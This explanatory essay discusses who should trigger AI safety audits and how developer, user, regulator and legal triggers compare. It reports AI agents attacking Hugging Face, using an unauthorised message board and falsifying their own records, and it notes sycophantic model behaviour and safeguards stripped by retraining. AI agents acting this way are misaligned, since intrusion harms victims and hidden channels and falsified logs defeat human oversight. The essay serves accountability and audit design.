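# Who should trigger AI safety audits: developers, users, regulators or the law

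## What an AI safety audit is and what can start one

In an artificial intelligence (AI) safety audit, an auditor systematically checks an AI system, or the company that developed it, against stated claims or standards and reports a conclusion. The auditor might check whether a chatbot refuses to help build a weapon, as its developer claims, or whether the developer protects its models from theft as its own security policy requires. Accountants do similar work on company finances, and inspectors do it on food, aircraft and nursing homes.

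Developers know much more about their systems than customers, governments or the public do, and they face commercial pressure to release them quickly. Much of what an outsider would need to see is confidential, sometimes for good reason. An auditor can look at the confidential material and publish a conclusion that other people can rely on.

Outside scrutiny of the most capable systems has so far been largely voluntary, but Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that there is momentum towards requiring audits and related assessments, with recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union and proposals in the US Congress. The dispute is over what should trigger an audit, which could be an invitation from the developer, a concern from a user, researcher or employee, a regulator's suspicion, or a law that covers every system or company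 of a certain kind.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification, although people often call any test of an AI model an audit. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation that operates it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can include both. It is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and then assures others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

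Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking exercises. This evaluation result alone does not show whether the developer has acted responsibly. If the developer has promised in its policy to add safeguards for any model that completes 25 or more, an auditor can verify the score, check for the safeguards and report whether the developer kept its promise. One audit may draw on many evaluations.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds two conditions for an effective external audit: the auditor needs formal access to the system, and the audit must reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on. Much published work falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on "system integration audits" of AI. Over half of the documents specified no explicit auditor role, and more than 66% of the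 audits were concepts or proposals. The reviewers judged that the audits were more like evaluations than formal audits.

What a pass means also depends on the standard used. Many developers of advanced AI have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will keep severe risks at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. A company that follows a weak framework could do well in a compliance review but badly in an adequacy review.

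Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

### Internal and third-party audits

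A company's own staff carry out an internal audit. They have easier access than outsiders and can correct problems before a release, but the findings are rarely shared outside the company. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outside stakeholders do not regard such audits as credible or independent. Brundage and colleagues say the same is true even when the internal auditors have some independence from the product teams.

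A third-party auditor is an auditor outside the company examined, whoever chooses or pays it, though usage varies on this point. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe three conventional types of audit. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a customer or other contractual partner conducts or commissions a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. They count the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as third-party, although Facebook engaged the non-profit organisation that did it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), by contrast, classes a contractor working for the developer as a second-party auditor and only an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer as a third party.

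### Five questions about any audit

The labels are less confusing if one asks separately who starts the audit, who chooses the auditor, who pays for the audit, who carries it out and who sees the result.

A law can trigger a safety audit and still leave the developer to decide everything else about it. Suppose a country requires every large AI developer to undergo an audit once a year but sets no further rules. Larkfield AI, an invented company, could meet that requirement in the following way. It invites three consulting firms to bid and picks the one that proposes the narrowest scope. It pays the fee from its own budget, and the firm would like next year's contract as well. Larkfield decides that the consultants will interview staff while its own engineers test the model. The board receives the report in confidence, and the company announces on its website that it has completed its annual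 audit.

Raji and colleagues warn that in this kind of arrangement, where the audited company selects and pays the auditor, determines scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company conducts itself. They point out that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, defined "independent" auditors as ones that the audited platform chooses and pays. A voluntary audit would be more independent than Larkfield's compulsory one if the developer let an outside body name the auditor, drew the fee from a common fund and published the findings.

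Existing schemes in other US industries combine the answers in many ways. The following examples come from the survey by Raji and colleagues.

| Subject | What starts the audit | Who selects and pays the auditor | Who carries it out | Public disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Law covers all | Audited company | Private auditor | No |
| Greenhouse gas reports (California) | Law covers all | Audited company | Private auditor | Yes |
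| Nursing homes | Law covers all | Regulator | Public agency | Yes |
| Medical devices (single audit programme) | Assessed risk | Audited company | Private auditor | No |
| Clinical trials | Complaint | Regulator | Public agency | No |
| Medicines after approval | Assessed risk or complaint | Regulator | Public agency | Yes |

The law covers every company or institution in the top three rows, but the arrangements differ in each row. The survey treats selection and payment as one item, though in practice they are often but not always combined. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor's fee could come from insurers, an industry levy or a pool of money that a regulator administers. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

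Disclosure can vary in degree, although the table lists it only as yes or no. Homewood and colleagues describe a range from no disclosure, to acknowledging only that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Different readers can also receive different versions of the same report.

### The four triggers

A trigger is the request, event, suspicion, date or legal threshold that causes an audit to begin.

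The simplest trigger is an invitation from the developer. A company may want to reassure customers or insurers, or need an outside account of something that went wrong. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working through seven questions agreed in advance.

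An audit can also begin with a complaint from someone outside management, such as a user who reports a harmful answer, a researcher who finds a weakness, or an employee who says the company skipped a test. The person complaining usually cannot open the company's records, so a complaint leads to an audit only if the company or an authority takes it up. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from medicines and devices and flags products with repeated complaints for further inspection. Outsiders can still examine whatever is public. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Verma and colleagues call that study an audit. Raji and colleagues note that such outside oversight is not conventionally counted as auditing, although it has led to some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic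 harm.

A regulator that suspects a problem can compel an audit if it has the legal power to demand access. Its suspicion may rest on complaints, an incident or a pattern it associates with risk. A for-cause audit is one opened because something suggests a fault in a particular system or company. Both complaints and regulators' suspicions lead to for-cause audits, and often a complaint is what raises the regulator's suspicion. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections tend to start from complaints or signs of risk, because agencies lack the staff to inspect everyone.

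A class-wide audit is one that the law requires of every system or company that meets a definition, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. In a variant, the authority selects members of the class at random, as the US Federal Communications Commission's scheme does for telecommunications equipment already on the market.

A class trigger must specify when the audit takes place and who must undergo it. A date or a release can set the timing. Brundage and colleagues would base the timing on how quickly the subject of the audit changes: an audit once or twice a year for a company's governance and safety culture, a review after each major training run, release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring for the behaviour of a system in daily use. They argue that a sound conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer updates the system.

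A threshold or a type of use can determine who is in the class. Thresholds may be based on revenue, spending or computing power. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, US laws and bills commonly set the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Such figures are easier to apply than a direct measure of capability, but they can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues give the example of early rules that counted the computing power used in a model's initial training. Developers now rely more on later stages of training and on extra computation when the model answers, which a count of initial training leaves out.

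The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies many systems by their use, and it treats those for hiring, grading students or identifying people from their faces as high-risk. Its rules for them include an assessment of whether they comply with the Act. These rules had not yet taken effect in late 2026. An outside body performs the assessment only in certain cases, and Verma and colleagues give biometric systems as the main example.

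Any definition of a class of systems will include some harmless ones and leave out some dangerous ones. For instance, a narrow model trained on biological data might be dangerous even if it is well below a threshold for general capability.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose 25 companies each offer a medical chatbot, and five of the chatbots recommend dangerous doses in long conversations. Prevalence is the share of tested systems that have a given fault, here five in 25, or 20%. An auditor tests all 25 and flags four of the five faulty chatbots. Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that a test flags, here 80%. The auditor also passes 18 of the 20 sound chatbots. Specificity is the share of sound systems that a test passes, here 90%.

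One faulty chatbot has now passed the audit. If a hospital adopts it for that reason, the hospital is relying on false reassurance, which is unwarranted confidence in a faulty system because it passed an audit. Homewood and colleagues list a "false sense of security" among the possible drawbacks of third-party reviews.

Screening means testing all 25 chatbots, whether or not they show any sign of trouble, while case-by-case testing covers only those that patients have complained about. The auditor may use the same test in both. If complaints tend to indicate the fault, it will be more common among the chatbots that drew complaints, so a flag there is more likely to be correct. But with case-by-case testing, a fault can go undetected because nobody complained and no audit began, as well as because the audit missed it.

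Real audits combine many tests with the auditor's judgement, so one pair of percentages will seldom describe them. The percentages are also hard to obtain, because someone has to know which systems truly have the fault, and an auditor at a real company doesn't. Goyal and colleagues measured the errors of one kind of fairness audit by training 1,650 small models themselves, so that they knew the true gap between each model's average predictions for two groups.

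### Where the four views part

People disagree about whether companies will invite serious scrutiny unless they are required to. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites comments on both sides. The trade union federation AFL-CIO considered voluntary evaluations insufficient, while OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough on at least some issues, including testing before release. NTIA favoured requirements "where warranted", but acknowledged the lack of settled standards and the burden on smaller firms. A US Chamber of Commerce body put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another group called such costs modest compared with those of developing the system.

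The views also differ on whether suspicion is a good reason to start an audit. For-cause audits work best if faults leave signs that users, employees or regulators can notice in time. The case for class-wide audits is stronger if a dangerous fault can stay hidden until it does damage. Either kind of audit would draw on a small workforce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. A broad mandate could fund training for more auditors, but it could also encourage hurried, low-quality work.

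People who agree on what should trigger an audit may still disagree about how much confidence a pass deserves and whether the public should be told about a failure. People also dispute what compulsory audits have achieved in other fields. Public companies in the United States must have their finances audited, which shows that outsiders can examine highly sensitive records under professional rules. But financial auditing failed badly at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning consulting fees from the company.

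## Audits that developers start themselves

A developer decides when to train a new model, and its staff see test results before any customer or official does. Some models never reach customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release drove most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A law requiring an audit at release would not have covered this model, and a regulator could hardly have asked about it without knowing it existed.

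Developers also have the model, the records of its behaviour and the people who can explain both, all of which an auditor needs. They can keep pace with new releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who visited once a year would see about one release in three. Developers can act on a bad result immediately by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or stopping a training run, while a regulator may need evidence and a legal process to do the same.

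In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an AI testing organisation, examine models they used internally. METR could read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and review confidential evidence about the companies' controls. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over its report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving AI agents across all the major AI companies.

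The July attack is also the best evidence against the claim that developers know first. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. It did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of this. OpenAI had the information, but it had not reached the people who could have ordered an investigation.

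### What sets off a company's own tests

Developers state in their published safety frameworks when they will test a model for dangerous abilities. They may test after a jump in computing power or measured capability, before a planned release or internal use, or when a set period has passed.

Early frameworks set numerical thresholds for some of these triggers. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. That same year, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's initial training.

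A compute trigger is easy to check, but whether it requires a test can depend on which earlier model the company uses as the baseline. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from the previous section, promises a full round of tests at every fourfold increase in compute. It trains a model with three times the compute of its last tested model, and then another with three times as much again. Neither needs testing if Larkfield compares each model with its predecessor, but the second does if the baseline is the last tested model, because it has nine times that model's compute. A compute trigger also misses gains that come from better tools or from letting a model work for longer, which an elapsed-time trigger is meant to catch.

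Capability triggers match people's worries more closely, but they are somewhat circular, because a company must test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Developers can get round this by running cheap automated tests often and expensive ones only when the scores rise. Gomez and colleagues report that models released in 2025 crossed thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the companies' own frameworks.

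Release is the simplest trigger, but it comes too late for some risks. An unreleased model can do damage if an employee misuses it, someone steals it, or it acts harmfully by itself. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance largely did not cover the internal use of such models. The harm in the July attack came during testing, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' cybersecurity capabilities with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products.

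All of these triggers start evaluations rather than audits. Auditors would check whether the company ran its evaluations when its framework required them, whether the tests were good, and whether managers acted on the results. The company also writes the thresholds and can revise them, so the strength of its promise to test depends on its procedure for changing that promise.

### How an internal audit function would work

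A company can make it harder for its managers to ignore such promises by employing its own auditors. An internal audit function is a unit that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls. It reports to the board, so the managers whose work it examines do not control its findings. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies commonly have one.

Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer might set up an internal audit unit. The head of the unit, usually called the chief audit executive, begins by studying how the company works and ranking its risks. The auditors then list everything they could examine and draw up a plan for the coming months, which the board approves. Each audit therefore starts from a judgement about risk that the board has endorsed. The auditors can add rapid reviews when something changes.

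The authors sort the possible subjects into three levels.

| Level | What the auditors would check | How quickly the conclusions go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, protection against theft, response to incidents | At a moderate pace | Medium | Medium |
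| Governance | Who approves a release, how warnings reach the board, who can override a safeguard | Slowly | Low | Low |

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but a new way of tricking the model can make their conclusions obsolete. Audits at the lower levels of the table stay valid longer and need fewer machine learning specialists. They also cover the kind of failure OpenAI described in its August account of the attack, in which monitoring was inadequate and an early observation did not reach the right people. An internal auditor who had checked in June how research teams pass reports to security staff might have found the gap.

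The company would also have to decide who does the audit. Its own employees pose the smallest risk of leaks, but an outside firm looks more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed approach, where an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each of them only the access the task requires. The most sensitive material could stay in a "clean room", a controlled environment where an auditor can inspect it but not take it away. Gomez and colleagues would also vary how often audits take place depending on the subject, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for outside audits.

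The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires each signatory to assign responsibility for assurance about how it manages systemic risk, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether internal auditors, outside auditors or both provide that assurance.

The main doubt about internal audit is whether it can be independent. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Jonas Schuett that internal auditors might struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders, and might clash with the pace of releases. A board that shares the founder's priorities could approve an undemanding audit plan year after year. The case for internal audit at AI developers also rests on experience in other industries, because the paper by Gomez and colleagues studies design options and does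 not measure how many faults an internal audit unit would find.

### Whether buyers can rely on silence

An internal audit may improve a company's decisions, but outsiders seldom see the result. To inform them, the developer must invite an auditor they trust, and there is an economic argument that good developers will do so voluntarily. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyse sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it to buyers.

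Suppose the quality of AI developers is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay each developer its expected quality. If nobody has an audit, buyers cannot tell developers apart and pay everyone the average, 50. A developer with a quality of 80 can earn more by inviting an auditor and charging 80, and every other developer above 50 can gain in the same way. Buyers then realise that the unaudited developers lie between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25. This gives developers between 25 and 50 a reason to invite auditors too, which lowers the average of those that remain. The process repeats until only a developer at the very bottom has nothing to gain from an audit. No law is needed to bring this about, because buyers infer low quality from the lack of an audit.

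The result depends on audits being free. Let an audit cost 10. A developer of quality *t* that pays for one earns *t* − 10. If every developer below *t* stays silent, buyers pay the silent ones the average of that group, which is *t*/2. The marginal developer is the one for which the two amounts are equal:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

A developer of quality 30 will have the audit, because it keeps 20 after paying the auditor 10 and would get only 10 unaudited. A developer of quality 15 would keep only 5 after an audit, so it is better off unaudited. The worst fifth of developers therefore remain unaudited. Boyan Jovanovic analysed costly disclosure of this kind in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982).

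Buyers in this example pay 10 for developers whose average quality is 10, so they don't overpay on average. But they cannot tell a developer of quality 19 from one of quality 2. That may not matter much if quality means how well a chatbot writes letters, but if it means how well a company controls a dangerous model, the developers that most need an audit are the ones that go without one.

The cut-off is always twice the cost of the audit, until the cost reaches 50 and nobody has an audit. A cost of 20 would leave the bottom 40% unaudited, and a cost of 2 only the bottom 4%. People who favour voluntary audits can therefore propose making them cheaper instead of mandatory, for example with public subsidies or shared testing tools. But the fee is only part of the cost. Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist giving access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and private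 data, and that outsiders can misuse even ordinary access to copy a model or recover some of its training data. An audit also takes up senior researchers' time and may find something embarrassing.

The model also assumes that the price buyers will pay reflects the full benefit of quality. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on people who never bought it. Suppose buyers pay only a quarter as much for each point of quality, because three-quarters of the benefit goes to others. A developer of quality *t* is then indifferent between an audit and silence when *t*/4 − 10 = *t*/8, which gives *t* = 80. Four developers in five now stay silent, even though the audit and its price are the same.

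Another difficulty is that a silent developer may not be hiding anything. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that managers can withhold bad news if investors are unsure whether the managers have any news. Similarly, outsiders cannot tell an AI developer that has never examined a risk from one that has examined it and hidden the answer, which gives developers a reason to avoid looking. A buyer who tried to interpret OpenAI's silence in mid-July would have learned nothing, because OpenAI did not yet know.

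The argument from silence is strongest where audits are cheap, customers bear the harm, and everyone knows that the developer has tested its product. Large business customers can bring the market closer to these conditions by refusing to buy from unaudited suppliers. Catastrophic risks are very far from meeting them.

### The White House Accord

Governments can try to change these incentives without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

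- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor

The companies joined voluntarily, and the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. In June, the president ordered a separate voluntary scheme for government testing of models before release.

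The six companies first agreed to deadlines on 3 December 2026, after meeting officials. CNA (2026) reports that they agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, with each company saying it "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

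Companies will hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors need standards to audit against, so their early work may mostly be helping to define them. The milestones listed in CNA's report include no date for a first completed audit and no mention of publication.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor could assess controls it had helped to design, or accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai heads a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined. The signatories have said they will meet regularly to establish standards, which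 could help to define them. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The Accord improves on a purely private invitation in one respect. A company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor by a certain date cannot easily pretend later that the question never arose. Outsiders can check whether it hired one, so they can infer more from its silence. But a company can keep this promise by commissioning a weak audit. The Accord was still voluntary in early December, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes critics who consider leaving safety to the companies an unacceptable risk. They include Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits to be compulsory for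 all frontier developers.

### Embedded evaluators

Two of the signatories had already promised something closer to continuous inspection. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over time, with much more access than a visitor, but answers to an outside organisation.

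Auditors embedded at a company don't have to wait for it to request an audit each time a model changes, and they may notice a worrying result before anyone there has decided that it deserves an audit. But they may find it harder to criticise staff they share an office with, especially when they need the company's goodwill to stay. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as one between a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger body of outside auditors with less access and more independence.

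Their experiments suggest when deep access is worthwhile. In one, they trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer that sometimes cheated by answering an auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. Seeing the model's internal calculations made a decisive difference to whether the auditor could detect the cheating. In a test of fairness, by contrast, asking more questions and using a larger auditing model helped more than seeing those calculations. If the pattern holds for larger models outside the laboratory, auditors most need deep access when the developer may be deceiving them, and a dishonest developer is the least likely to grant it voluntarily.

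The pledges leave the important terms unsettled, especially who selects the evaluators, what they may read, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes. The milestones of 3 December concern internal teams and hired auditors, and CNA's account of them does not mention embedded evaluators.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation that followed the July attack is an example of these terms in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail. It was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

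According to Forlini, OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to carry out the analysis. METR had been pressing for something similar. Late in July it publicly urged AI companies to log incidents of this kind and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

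The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood employee under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models for their analysis and valued that use at about $400,000.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how far they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed in its public appeal, and OpenAI added the seventh.

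The list left out some topics that METR had proposed. The investigators were not to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. The investigators could therefore report on the agents' conduct but could say little about the company's, which an audit of a developer would normally cover.

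OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the team studied, because nearly all the records they read came from those days. The period excluded unauthorised communication between agents during training in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and worked until late on 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents had reasoned and done. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts that it had selected, and a much larger set of the agents' messages, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators told OpenAI in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

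The investigators went back on 5 and 6 August. To see how much they were missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. Only three were in their collection. OpenAI later located six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search that they could understand. The agents in this enlarged collection accounted for well over 95% of the messages.

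The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the extra data, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. This happened on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. The published report would have missed it if OpenAI had held to the original two days. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but the original agreement did not require it to.

The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The investigators found that this model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of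 the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a description of the general scope and terms of the investigators' work, which both sides had agreed at the outset could be included. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals marked in the text. Readers therefore know roughly where important material is missing, but they must trust the investigators about what it contained.

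The summary by Goyal and colleagues agrees with this account on the main facts, including the lack of access to the main model and OpenAI's right to redact. It leaves out that the six days were spread over three visits, two of them added later to fill gaps in the data. It also omits that OpenAI's own researchers had no access to the main model and that the investigators had a protected right to describe their terms. The summary calls this the sole external investigation, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, so the description may still be fair if "external" means independent.

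Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* for its small team, its narrow questions and OpenAI's power to redact. One argued that the report should not count as independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and suggested that the law should require such investigations once an incident reaches a set severity. Others thought the report was far better than having only OpenAI's version.

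The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write that they knew a critical report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and believe the exercise set an excellent precedent. An investigator appointed by law would have had less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations, but might also have had less help from the nine researchers who answered questions at an unusually busy time.

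## Audits that users, researchers and employees set off

People who use an AI system, or are harmed by its faults, can notice problems whether or not the developer wants to look for them. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 intrusion, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

Users also bring languages, purposes and situations that no test plan foresaw, and they vastly outnumber testers. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. A developer that tries 10,000 conversations before release has slightly less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the public then holds 100 million conversations, the fault will occur about 1,000 times. If one affected person in 200 reports it, the developer will receive about five reports, but about 995 other people will have received the bad advice without reporting it.

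### Users who test a system together

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) named an existing practice in which people notice odd behaviour in a system they use, form a theory about it and test the theory. From several real cases, the researchers argued that users can find harmful behaviour that organised audits miss, even when they know nothing about the underlying algorithm. A follow-up, *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), notes that users in these cases came together without anyone organising them.

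In 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and checked which face appeared in the preview. Twitter ran a larger test, found a small difference in favour of white faces, and in 2021 stopped cropping most photos automatically.

Complaints from users also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, within days of releasing it. Users said the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its tests before release had looked good, but none of the tests had specifically measured this fault. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

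No law required either company to investigate. Both acted after many people complained publicly about something anyone could check. Companies are less likely to investigate a fault that affects fewer people or is hard to show in a screenshot.

### Researchers who report flaws

Outside researchers can test a system more methodically. In red teaming, they try to make it misbehave, as an attacker would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models. Some models had weaker safeguards in less widely used languages. Customers could remove the safeguards from other models by retraining them through the developer's own service.

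Much of this work broke the companies' terms of service, which prohibited attempts to get round safeguards. The researchers knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had documented what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made new accounts hard to open. Companies could also sue under US laws against unauthorised access to computers and against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with their research, so it is hard to know how much research these risks prevented.

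One proposal sets out two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise such researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any it suspends by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This arrangement, known as coordinated disclosure, gives the company time to fix the flaw before the public learns of it.

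A safe harbour could give malicious users an excuse. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what someone did, judged afterwards, so claiming to be a researcher would not be enough. They also argue that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed it to be. Universities and other trusted bodies could authorise researchers instead and answer for any misuse.

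Companies have adopted parts of the safe harbour proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers against third-party claims. HackerOne's announcement lists customers, including Anthropic, but names no organisation that has adopted the safe harbour. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne wants to build on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research.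 A company's promise can protect a researcher only from civil claims by that company.

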